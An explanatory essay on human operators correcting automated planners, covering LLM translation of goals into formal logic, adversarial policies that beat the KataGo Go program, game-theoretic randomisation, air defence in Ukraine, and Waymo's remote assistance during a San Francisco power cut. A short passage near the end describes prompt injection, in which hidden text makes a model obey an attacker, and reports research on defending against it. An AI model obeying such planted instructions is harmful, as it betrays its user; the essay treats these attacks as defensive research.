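Most organisations don't have an LTL expert on every shift, and experts make mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues tested students taking an applied logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, the mathematical study of software correctness. Translating English into LTL was the most common source of errors. The project began after a robotics researcher made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out.

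A language model could do the translating instead. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 plain-English goals. PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems. Employees of the researchers' company, Filuta AI, wrote the goals, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the planner's model. The language models gave the right answer in 92% to 96% of cases.

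Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express in the planner's terms, and the correct response was to say so. Depending on the model, the translator produced a formal goal anyway for two to four of these 45. Such errors were much more common before the researchers added examples of inexpressible goals to the prompt. They matter in unanticipated situations because they can mislead the operator. If an operator types "avoid the fog" and the translator reports that the planner has no term for fog, the operator can list the cells to avoid instead. If the translator produces a valid formula about something else, the operator may believe that the planner now accounts for the fog.

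These goals described only what should be true at the end, which is simpler than a condition on the whole plan. The models also received a description of the planner's actions and objects. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the 20 language models it tested struggled to turn instructions into fully correct PDDL when given no examples.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six language models on temporal conditions. Each model translated 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged the 450 formulas by hand. The models were right on a single attempt between 63% and 83% of the time.

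The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. Only about five of the 30 attempts were correct. A typical wrong formula meant "always (if neither condition is in force, the override is allowed)". This does not restrict what happens when one of the conditions *is* in force, so a system could allow the override then as well. Similarly, an operator who means that a drone may photograph site A except in fog might give the planner a rule that allows photographs in clear weather but does not forbid them in fog.

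*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much lower accuracy. Its system combines a language model with automatic checks and repairs. Of the formulas it produced, 93.7% were grammatically correct, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. General models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored between 7% and 15% on the same test. These figures aren't directly comparable with Newcomb and Ochoa's because the models, requirements and judging methods all differed.

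Part of the difficulty is *grounding*, which means connecting the words of a request to the planner's terms. A translation system may recognise the form "never go to X" and still fail to link "the street with the market" to road segment 14. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) describes a benchmark that separates these two steps, and reports that earlier translation systems lacked accurate grounding. Many had relied on sentences that already had placeholders in place of the specific terms. The benchmark's sentences come from 43 templates, so operators' requests are likely to be more varied.

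### Checking the translation

Software can easily check a formula's grammar, and it can test whether any sequence of events would satisfy the formula and whether any would break it. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of formulas passed all these checks. Only 27.8% of all the formulas had the intended meaning, so at most about a third of those that passed were correct.

Another check is to run the translation several times and look for disagreement. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the model with the best single-attempt accuracy also varied its formulas the most, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways, so comparing the text of its formulas would have caused false alarms. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since four of the six models got the manual override requirement wrong in all five attempts.

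The translator can also translate the formula back into English for the operator. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula, and recommend a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. They found the explanations helpful but did not test whether operators could use them to catch mistakes.

The evidence on how well people check formal rules is discouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid, written in a relative of LTL, and asked whether every plan that obeyed them would win. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so approving everything would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve rules, which made them more accurate on valid rules than on faulty ones. They did no better when the rules were in English instead of symbols, and they were about as confident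 when they were wrong as when they were right.

Participants in that experiment had to imagine every plan that the rules allowed. Checking whether a formula matches one's own request is easier. But an operator who overlooks the missing rule about fog makes the same sort of error, because the formula permits plans that it should rule out.

Seeing the new plan helps people notice some mistakes. *I Want It That Way* (2023) describes MeetMate, a meeting scheduler in which a language model turned chat messages into constraints and a solver suggested times. In a trial with ten users, the language model made 14 errors. The most common was faulty code, as when a request for a meeting after 11:00 became a constraint that allowed only meetings before 11:00. A user can notice that error because the suggested time is earlier than the one they asked for.

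The users still couldn't tell *what* had gone wrong, because MeetMate showed them neither the constraints nor the code. After the software reversed a condition about the next 24 hours, one user concluded that it was ignoring the current time. Others rephrased requests that the software couldn't fulfill. A separate check was supposed to catch such requests, but in tests it was right only about 80% of the time. MeetMate used GPT-3. A current model would probably make fewer errors, but users would have just as much trouble diagnosing the ones that remained.

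A single plan also shows only one behaviour that a constraint allows. The software could add one example that the constraint forbids and another that it barely permits. In the drone example, the barely permitted case might be "drone 1 photographs A in fog: allowed", which an operator would immediately recognise as wrong. The benchmark for grounding already includes example sequences of this kind, so designers could build such a check.

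### Constraints that a solver enforces

Once a hard constraint is translated correctly, a solver can't return a plan that breaks it according to the solver's model. An aircraft may still drift into a forbidden cell if the model is wrong about the wind.

When a language model writes the plan itself, an instruction such as "stay under 900 dollars" becomes part of the text from which the model generates its answer. The instruction makes a plan within the budget more likely but doesn't rule out plans that exceed it. In *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning* (Miin and Wei, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo met all the hard constraints, such as the budget and the rules of the accommodation, in 28% of its plans for 180 travel requests. The figure rose to 43% when the researchers rewrote the prompt by hand to stress the constraints the model often broke. Newer models may obey such instructions more often,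 but the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

Designers can enforce constraints on a language model's plans by adding a separate program that rejects any plan that breaks a rule. But the rule must be in a formal language, so a person or program still has to translate the operator's sentence correctly. The checking program also needs accurate facts about the plan. If the language model underestimates the price of a hotel, the checking program can approve a trip that is over budget.

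A solver that receives "before 11:00" instead of "after 11:00" will enforce the mistranslated constraint as strictly as a correct one, while a language model that has the operator's original message may detect the contradiction. The language model may also interpret "keep away from the market" without a predefined term for markets, and look up which streets the market occupies. The bakery could use a language model to turn the request into a list of streets, show the operator the list, and have the solver enforce the ban once the operator confirms the list.

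## Adversaries who change their tactics

The bakery can ban its van from the market streets every Thursday for years, because the stallholders don't care which way the van goes. But if the operator bans the High Street after a thief robs a delivery van there, the thief can wait on Mill Street instead, and the ban then sends the van past him every morning.

Unlike fog, an opponent looks for the cases that a planner handles worst. An earlier calculation showed that five plans picked at random will probably include a good one, even if 70% of the planner's options share a fault. The calculation assumes that the fault doesn't depend on which plans are picked, but an opponent who can predict the plans will make the fault affect those plans.

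The opponent can also respond to an operator's correction. Fog leaves P′, the probabilities in the actual environment, the same whatever policy the planner adopts, but an opponent can change tactics in response to the policy. P′ then depends on the policy, so entering a correction that is accurate at the time can itself make the correction wrong.

### Searching for a way to beat KataGo

The clearest experiments on this come from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Go programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

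Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program for the single purpose of beating KataGo:

1. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network as often as it liked but could not inspect the network's internal numbers.
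3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and later to versions that searched more.

The first weakness found was that KataGo could end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker steered the game into positions where KataGo passed even though the attacker was ahead on points under the rules in force. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

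Wang and colleagues then added a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass might still change the result. The rule is much like a hard constraint set by an operator. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version, which otherwise played about as well as before.

Researchers repeated the search against the protected KataGo and found a different weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attacker forms a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker then encircles the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

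| KataGo's search per move | Rule against early passing | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | No | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | No | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Searching more helped, but far too little to make the program safe.

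The attacker isn't good at Go. According to *Human games*, a page on the same site, Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat it convincingly. But a Go expert on the team learned its trick by studying its games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from software. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose.

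### How well the repairs lasted

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by changing its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which a player was setting the trap. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version, even when that version used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly altered form of the trap.

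*Beyond the Board*, by the same research group, reports that a new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attacker's games to the training. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report these later rounds and compare three kinds of defence:

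- **Training on known traps.** This was the developers' method. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, for 8% of the computing that the defence had taken. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** Given a little search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had already met. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A newly trained one won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
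- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's network. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

They conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but hard to defend against an attacker who adapts. The variations on the trap look trivial to a person, who can defend against all of them in much the same way, but the program had to learn them almost one by one.

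After nine rounds of repairs, the program was harder to beat than the original, at least when it searched deeply, and attackers needed more computing to beat it. Some older weaknesses of Go programs have gone for good. Wang writes in an online comment that targeted countermeasures have stopped players from consistently beating top programs with two of them, a complicated opening sequence and a tactic called the ladder.

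Results from another field, the study of *prompt injection*, are also more encouraging. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The defender's resistance to attacks it had not been trained on rose almost steadily. But the attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the defender may have faced less varied attacks than a determined human would devise.

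The Go attackers could also practise against an exact copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, which many opponents cannot do. Used without further training against two other very strong programs, the ring trap won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An opponent who can buy or steal a copy of a planner may learn as quickly as the Go attackers did, but one who meets it a few times a year and never sees its software will learn much more slowly.

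These experiments don't settle how vulnerable today's Go programs are. According to KataGo's training site, the July 2026 release was the first official one to support transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. Tseng and colleagues showed that a transformer doesn't remove the weakness by itself, but they tested a different, weaker network two years earlier.

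### Planning for the best reply

A planner can also account for the opponent's response before making its first move. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern road, and an opponent can wait to ambush it on one of them. The table shows the convoy's chance of getting through.

| | Opponent waits in the north | Opponent waits in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Convoy goes south | 1.0 | 0.4 |

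If the planner must name one road and the opponent will find out which, it should choose the south and accept 0.4. It can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability of going north. The convoy gets through with probability

1 − 0.8p if the opponent waits in the north, and 0.4 + 0.6p if the opponent waits in the south

The first figure falls as p rises and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they are equal:

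1 − 0.8p = 0.4 + 0.6p, so p = 3/7

A convoy that goes north three times in seven gets through with probability 23/35, or about 0.66, wherever the opponent waits, even if the opponent knows those odds of going north.

Game theorists call a random choice like this a *mixed strategy*. In general, if aᵢⱼ is the result when plan i meets the opponent's action j, the planner chooses the probabilities pᵢ to

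maximise (the minimum of Σ pᵢaᵢⱼ over all the opponent's actions j)

This resembles robust optimisation, with the opponent's actions in place of the range of bad conditions, except that the planner may mix its plans. In the convoy example, mixing raises the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.66. When neither side can gain by changing its mix alone, the pair of mixes is a *Nash equilibrium*. Here the opponent's best mix is also to wait in the north three times in seven.

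The guarantee depends on keeping the choice of road secret. If the opponent's scouts see the convoy set off and the ambush party has time to move, choosing at random is useless and the convoy should go south. The 0.66 is also an average, calculated before a road is drawn. A convoy that draws the north road and meets the opponent there has a 0.2 chance of success, and its commander may find it hard to justify the decision to a board of inquiry even though the planner used the correct probabilities.

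### The missing aircrew

Walsh and colleagues applied the same method to a military rescue in their RAND study. In their invented scenario, an aircraft belonging to Blue, the friendly side, has come down during a surveillance flight over the territory of Red, a state that isn't friendly. Blue wants to recover the crew and, as a lower priority, to secure or destroy the sensitive equipment on board. Such events are rare and differ from each other, so there is no body of past data for software to learn from.

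The work therefore divides between experts and the machine:

1. Experts describe the situation with a few yes-or-no statements, such as "Blue controls the air" and "the crew is broadcasting its position". They also list what each side can do in each of two rounds.
2. For each link between a statement and an action, the experts supply two *causal strengths* between −1 and 1. One measures how far the presence of the first thing makes the second more or less likely, and the other does this for its absence. To keep the task manageable, experts choose among low (0.3), medium (0.6) and high (0.9), with a plus or minus sign, or enter zero for no effect.
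3. The commander's priorities become a score, 0.8 for the crew and 0.2 for the equipment.
4. The software discards any combination of actions that a side lacks the resources for. This reduces 64 possible strategies each to 27 for Red and 30 for Blue.
5. For each of the 810 remaining pairs of strategies, the software calculates how likely the crew and the equipment are to end up secure. It then finds the equilibrium.

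Even this small model needs 134 causal strengths. Walsh and colleagues call supplying them an art and treat it as the analyst's essential contribution. For the example, they used illustrative values. The software returned a mix of two strategies for each side:

| Side | Share | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 66.8% | Send surveillance drones and set up regular contact with the crew | Secure or destroy the equipment |
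| Blue | 33.2% | Mobilise recovery teams | Neutralise threats to the crew |
| Red | 66.3% | Create a no-fly zone near the site | Disrupt satellite signals near the crew |
| Red | 33.7% | Negotiate over the crew's return and alert local citizens | Disrupt satellite signals near the crew |

A commander should question this result before using it. Two-thirds of the time, Blue devotes its second round to the equipment, although the crew counts four times as much. That may follow correctly from the causal strengths, or some of those strengths may be wrong. Red's behaviour is also odd, because its most frequent strategy opens with a no-fly zone even though, in the scenario, its leaders have privately signalled that they won't interfere with rescue flights.

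Walsh and colleagues give the combination of experts and software a suitability score of 192 for this task, compared with 138 for people alone. They rated how demanding the task is in various respects and how well each arrangement copes, then multiplied and added up the ratings, so the scores don't measure actual rescues or plans. More than half of the 54-point gap comes from a higher rating for "assuredness", a quality they don't mention when explaining the gap.

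The method assumes a perfectly rational opponent, as its developers acknowledge. A confused or badly informed Red might act differently, and Blue could then be guarding against the wrong thing. The model also limits Red to the listed actions. If Red sets up a false radio beacon to lure the rescuers and the list doesn't include that action, the equilibrium gives no protection against it. An operator who suspects a false beacon has to add it as an action and, if it belongs in the first round, specify twelve more causal strengths. Game-theoretic planning therefore accounts for an opponent who switches between known tactics, but a person or some other source still has to supply new ones.

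### When a constraint becomes a habit

Operators are more likely to impose a simple ban. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes how US Army staff might one day work with planning software. In one of its examples, someone tells the software, "the enemy has weaponized trees, so avoid trees when possible". That constraint is sensible at the time, but an enemy who notices that all units now keep to open ground can prepare for them there.

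In the convoy example, suppose the opponent has been waiting in the north and the operator tells the planner "never north". The convoy gets through every time while the opponent stays in the north. Once the opponent learns the rule and moves south, the convoy's chance of getting through falls to 0.4 and remains there for as long as the operator keeps the ban.

| Convoy's policy | Opponent waits in the north | Opponent waits in the south |
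|---|---|---|
| Never north | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| North 1/4 of the time | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| North 3/7 of the time | 0.66 | 0.66 |

If the operator thinks the opponent is in the north with probability q, the ban gives 0.4 + 0.6q, which beats the random mix when q is above 3/7 (about 43%). The drone example happens to have the same threshold. Unlike the fog, however, the opponent can respond to a ban. The convoy's ban gives the opponent a reason to leave the north, so q falls the longer the ban lasts.

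Compared with the mix, the ban gains 12/35 of a successful trip each time the opponent is still in the north and loses 9/35 each time the opponent is in the south, so the gains from three trips offset the losses from four. If the ban works for three days but stays in the software for a month, it does much more harm than good.

A better rule is to lift the ban after the first attack in the south and go back to the random mix. The convoy then has one bad trip because of the ban, and even one good trip beforehand more than makes up for it. If the planner changes to "never south" instead, the opponent can learn that pattern too, and keep the convoy switching roads by attacking one and then waiting on the other.

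An operator with a hunch can also shift the odds without imposing a ban. Going north a quarter of the time gives 0.80 if the hunch is right and 0.55 if the opponent has moved. With a random policy, the operator must leave the choice to the software, because the policy is no longer random if the operator overrules the draw whenever it looks unlucky.

News of a better weapon doesn't necessarily justify a ban either. Suppose the opponent acquires one that works only in the north and cuts the convoy's chance there from 0.2 to 0.05. Once the table is updated, the best mix sends the convoy north 39% of the time instead of 43%, and the guarantee drops from 0.66 to 0.63. "Never north" still guarantees only 0.4. The operator's information is more useful here as a correction to the planner's model than as a constraint.

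Bans have another drawback against an opponent who learns, because they leave the opponent fewer choices to prepare for. The convoy's operator removes the option voluntarily, whereas *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker who removes some of a game-playing program's legal moves. The reported effect on the program was −0.975 when its opponent could adapt and −0.841 when the opponent's play was fixed.

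Some constraints can be permanent. If a bridge in the north can't carry the convoy's lorries, a ban on using it will be right whatever the opponent does. Legal and moral limits can also be permanent, since a commander wouldn't lift them for a better chance of success. A permanent constraint can also make sense if it closes off a whole method of attack. In Go, the rule against early passing never stopped working, even though the attacker found another way to win. Similarly, in *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, the defences that held up best restricted where an AI agent could take the inputs for its actions from. They didn't rely on recognising malicious text, because an attacker can adapt to each new detector.

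A constraint that responds to the opponent's current tactics should be temporary. When an operator enters one, the software can prompt for an expiry date and for an event that would end it sooner, such as an attack in the south. Randomising suits repeated choices where the opponent can study past choices but not see the current one, and where no single option is best against everything the opponent can do.

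### Air defence in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides a public example of this kind of contest. Ukraine relies on the American-made Patriot system to stop Russian ballistic missiles. Patriot's software tracks a missile, predicts its path and works out where an interceptor can meet it. In 2025, Ukrainian officials reported that Russia had altered its missiles to manoeuvre in flight rather than follow a simple ballistic curve. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, said this made it much harder for the software to predict where a missile would be, according to *Američki sistemi Patriot u problemu* in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz. The same article reports that Ukraine shot down only one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June 2025.

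The defenders adapted too. *Moskva pritvrdzuje, Kyjev inovuje*, in the Slovak daily Pravda, quotes a Ukrainian member of parliament who calls the contest a technology race. He said that Ukraine passes information about Russian attacks to the interceptors' manufacturer so that it can improve them. One Patriot unit had shot down more than 140 ballistic missiles by the end of January 2026. *Україна кардинально змінила тактику застосування Patriot через дефіцит ракет*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report from July 2026, says that crews changed how they used the system, partly because they were short of interceptors, and that Russia then changed its attack tactics.

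Adevărul's *Rusia a obținut „semnăturile” sistemelor Patriot* reports that some experts see the missiles' abilities as a dangerous adaptation to Western systems, while others think most of them were part of the original design. Which view is right may make little difference for the defender's software, because a tactic that the opponent has always had but never used can be just as far outside the model as a new one.

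By the summer of 2026, Ukraine was stopping fewer ballistic missiles. A Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show* found that Ukraine had previously intercepted about a third of those fired in large attacks. According to the Ukrainian Air Force, it intercepted none of the 23 ballistic missiles or six other fast missiles fired on the night of 5 to 6 July.

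New flight profiles are only part of the explanation. Bloomberg found that interception rates had broadly risen and fallen with deliveries of interceptors, and that Russia was also firing more missiles at once. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts*, the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko says that delays in American satellite warnings force crews to use more interceptors. The shortage will not end soon. The United States has approved the sale of 500 more interceptors, but Mukhina (2026) reports in *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem* that they will be delivered only after 2030.

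The reports are good evidence that both sides kept changing their methods in response to each other. None of them describes an operator who added a constraint and got a better plan back, so they are weak evidence about steering a planner. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) explains that crews have minutes to deal with a ballistic missile, and sometimes only seconds for the final engagement. The adaptation described in the reports took place mostly between attacks, when crews could revise their tactics and engineers the equipment.

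### Deceiving and overloading the operator

The case for the operator is that they have information the planner lacks, but an opponent can tamper with it. Suppose the opponent spreads false reports of an ambush in the north and waits in the south. An operator who bans the north road after every report gets the convoy through whenever a report is true, and with probability 0.4 when it is false. If a share r of the reports is true, the convoy's average chance of getting through is 0.4 + 0.6r, which is better than the random mix only when r is above 3/7. If the opponent can fake more than four reports in seven, the operator would do better to ignore them all and let the planner choose the road at random.

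An opponent can also overload the operator's limited attention, and can choose when to do so. Russia's large attacks combine missiles with swarms of drones meant to saturate the defences and distract radar operators, according to The Straits Times. The Associated Press reports that decoys force the defenders to track many threats at once and ration their interceptors.

Machines can be deceived too, as when KataGo, a superhuman Go program, was confident in lost positions. But a trick that fools a machine may not fool a person, or the reverse. The novice easily beat the attacking program that had defeated KataGo, although that program had trained against KataGo and not against him. An opponent who faces a planner and an alert operator together may have to find a trick that works on both.

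That protection disappears if the operator relies on the planner's own assessment. Someone watching the trap form would have seen KataGo's estimated chance of winning stay above 99% until it was almost too late to act. A person who knew about the trap could have ignored the number and looked for the ring of stones. The Go paper didn't test that arrangement, but it notes that people can easily teach novices how to avoid the trap.

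## Time, workload and the chance that every step succeeds

The fifth condition requires the operator to notice a problem (such as a trap forming), state it and get a better plan back while that plan can still help.

### Where the minutes go

The response has five parts. The operator notices that something is wrong, works out what it means for the plan, and states a constraint. The solver then computes a new plan, and the operator checks it. If the first attempt fails, the last three parts repeat, so with n attempts

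response time = notice + understand + n × (state + solve + check)

This has to be shorter than the time until the better plan stops being available, and that plan may still be available after the original plan is due to start. Suppose the bakery's software shows the route at 5:30 and the driver is due to leave at 5:40 with a printed route sheet. If the van leaves on time, the best route that avoids the High Street delivers the last bread at 6:55, so the van can leave five minutes late and still meet the seven o'clock deadline. The operator therefore has 15 minutes, until 5:45.

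| Part of the response | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice that the route uses the closed street | 7 minutes |
| Work out that the bread will be late | 2 minutes |
| Enter the ban | 2 minutes |
| Solve again | 10 seconds |
| Check the new route | 3 minutes |

One attempt takes just over 14 minutes and two take more than 19, which is too long, so the operator has to ban the right stretch of road the first time. A faster solver would save at most ten seconds. A display that helped the operator notice the problem in two minutes instead of seven would leave time for a second attempt.

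In larger problems, the solver can take much of the time. In RAND's air-planning case, the exact solver needed ten minutes to do better than a quick rule. Plans can also go out of date while people check them, because vehicles that keep moving are no longer where the solver assumed. The solver therefore has to start from their predicted positions or leave the details to the vehicles.

Faster planning can also make checking the slowest step. According to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force, a coalition trial showed that AI can cut battle planning from minutes to seconds and expand the options while humans stay in charge. The summary doesn't include figures for how many of the options were sound or how long people took to check them. In a hypothetical case where staff need 15 minutes to draft three plans and two minutes to check each one, the whole job takes 21 minutes. If software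 drafts ten plans in ten seconds and staff check them all, it still takes just over 20 minutes. Checking only the software's top three would cut that to just over six minutes, but the software's ranking would then determine which seven plans nobody examines.

### How often a planner should interrupt

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often a planner should ask an operator to consider a new plan. Participants supervised a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles on missions much like those in the experiment on reweighting the objective.

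The planner could produce a new schedule within seconds, but the experimenters let it announce one only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When the planner had a schedule it scored higher than the current one, a button lit up green and a sound played. Participants could also ask for a new schedule at any time.

More frequent prompts raised workload and lowered both operator and system performance. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), about 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them, and at least a third ignored the set intervals for prompts. Participants who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them.

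The last comparison is weaker evidence than the first because participants chose whether to follow the prompts, whereas the experimenters set the interval. Cummings and colleagues also found that people with video game experience cooperated more with the planner, and these people may be better at the task whether or not they cooperate.

If comparing two schedules takes 12 seconds, an operator who responds to every prompt spends roughly 10% of the time on comparisons at the 120-second interval, 27% at 45 seconds and 40% at 30 seconds. All other tasks have to fit into the remaining time.

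In the follow-up by Clare and colleagues, 29 people each flew three 15-minute missions, one at each starting interval. This time they could change the interval to between 1 and 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off. They did so in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting interval still had a strong influence.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of the average intervals chosen |
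|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds |

The medians leave out the ten missions in which somebody turned the prompts off.

Operators who could adjust the interval were about equally busy, and rated their workload about the same, whichever interval they started with. However, those who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, while those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets. Being able to adjust the interval therefore seems to have helped operators manage their workload, but Clare and colleagues report no overall gain in performance.

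The cause of the difference is unclear, because the starting interval had no significant effect on how often people looked at new schedules on average. The prompts may have distracted people even when they did not respond to them. Each mission also used a different scenario, and small differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. The average interval people chose did not correlate with any measure of performance, so the experiment doesn't establish 45 seconds as the best setting.

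The best replanning rate also depends on the goal. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, a conference version of the follow-up, Maere and Clare (2010) report that more replanning led to more targets destroyed but worse target tracking.

The prompts also contained no information about events outside the planner's model, such as fog, and an operator who evaluates 30 prompts in 15 minutes has less time to consider such events. Designers can reduce the interruptions by requiring a minimum gain before the planner prompts the operator, like the 5% threshold in the reweighting experiment.

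### Planning around the operator's attention

A planner can also arrange the mission so that the operator has less to do at once. Siboulet, Bit-Monnot and colleagues, in *Plan Generation for Multi-Robot Missions Requiring Active Operator Involvement*, treat the operator's attention as a limited resource. In their missions, ground robots and drones cross an area to carry out tasks, some of which must happen at the same time or in a fixed order.

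The operator can closely supervise only one task at a time. Let Sₘ be 1 if the operator supervises task m and 0 otherwise, and let Tₘ and Dₘ be the task's start time and duration. For every pair of tasks m and m′, the plan has to satisfy one of these:

Sₘ + Sₘ′ ≤ 1, or Tₘ + Dₘ < Tₘ′, or Tₘ′ + Dₘ′ < Tₘ

The operator can supervise both tasks only if one finishes before the other starts. A plan's score includes credit for each supervised task, weighted by the task's relevance, and for letting the operator watch as robots reach informative places.

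A second limit covers what Siboulet and colleagues call background mental load, the effort of remembering what all the robots are doing. Each task has a load number, each moving robot counts as 1, and the designers set a maximum. In a demonstration with two ground robots and three drones, the fastest plan had many tasks running at once and exceeded the maximum.

Suppose the operator's maximum load is 6 and three robots are about to start tasks with a load of 3 each. The planner can delay one of them, which reduces the load from 9 to 6. Adding a constraint can't make the plan faster, so the mission may take longer, but the operator has time to think.

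The load numbers come from earlier observations of operators, and they don't measure how tired or distracted a particular person is that day. The method also assumes the robots could complete the mission alone, so it schedules the supervision that designers expect. A surprise adds unscheduled work, which the operator can absorb only if the designers set the maximum load well below what a person can handle.

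### Why unusual events arrive together

A company that supervises many vehicles can share a few operators among them if the vehicles need help at different times. If each of 800 vehicles independently has a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, about eight will need it, and almost never more than 20.

A shared cause removes that regularity, because a power cut, a flood or a software fault can make hundreds of vehicles need help in the same minute. Unanticipated situations are especially likely to do this, because vehicles that run the same software have the same gaps in their models. The event may also reduce the help available by cutting off the operators' communications or keeping emergency crews busy elsewhere.

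Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, depends on sharing remote assistance agents among vehicles. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

When a car's software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a question, and an available agent answers. Agents don't watch particular cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what the agent can see and do. The agent has live and recorded video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the software perceives. If cones are in an odd pattern at a construction site, the software might ask which lane they close. The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

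These are forms of steering. Reporting a closed lane adds a constraint, and proposing a path is close to editing the plan by hand. The car's software evaluates the advice and can reject it. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo says that agents answer in seconds, on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before an agent replies.

The car's ability to reject advice protects it from bad advice only if its software recognises the advice as bad. All the companies that answered Senator Markey claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. According to his office, a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

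### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited at the junction for the answer.

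In a filing to California's transport regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

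Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the regulator's category for cars that can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

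A hypothetical example shows how a normally well-staffed team can fall behind so quickly. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each answer takes half a minute. That is 1,500 minutes of work an hour, and 70 agents can do 4,200. If 800 of the cars start sending a request every five minutes, the work rises to 5,900 minutes and a queue forms. The queue stops growing once enough cars are standing still, because a waiting car sends no further requests.

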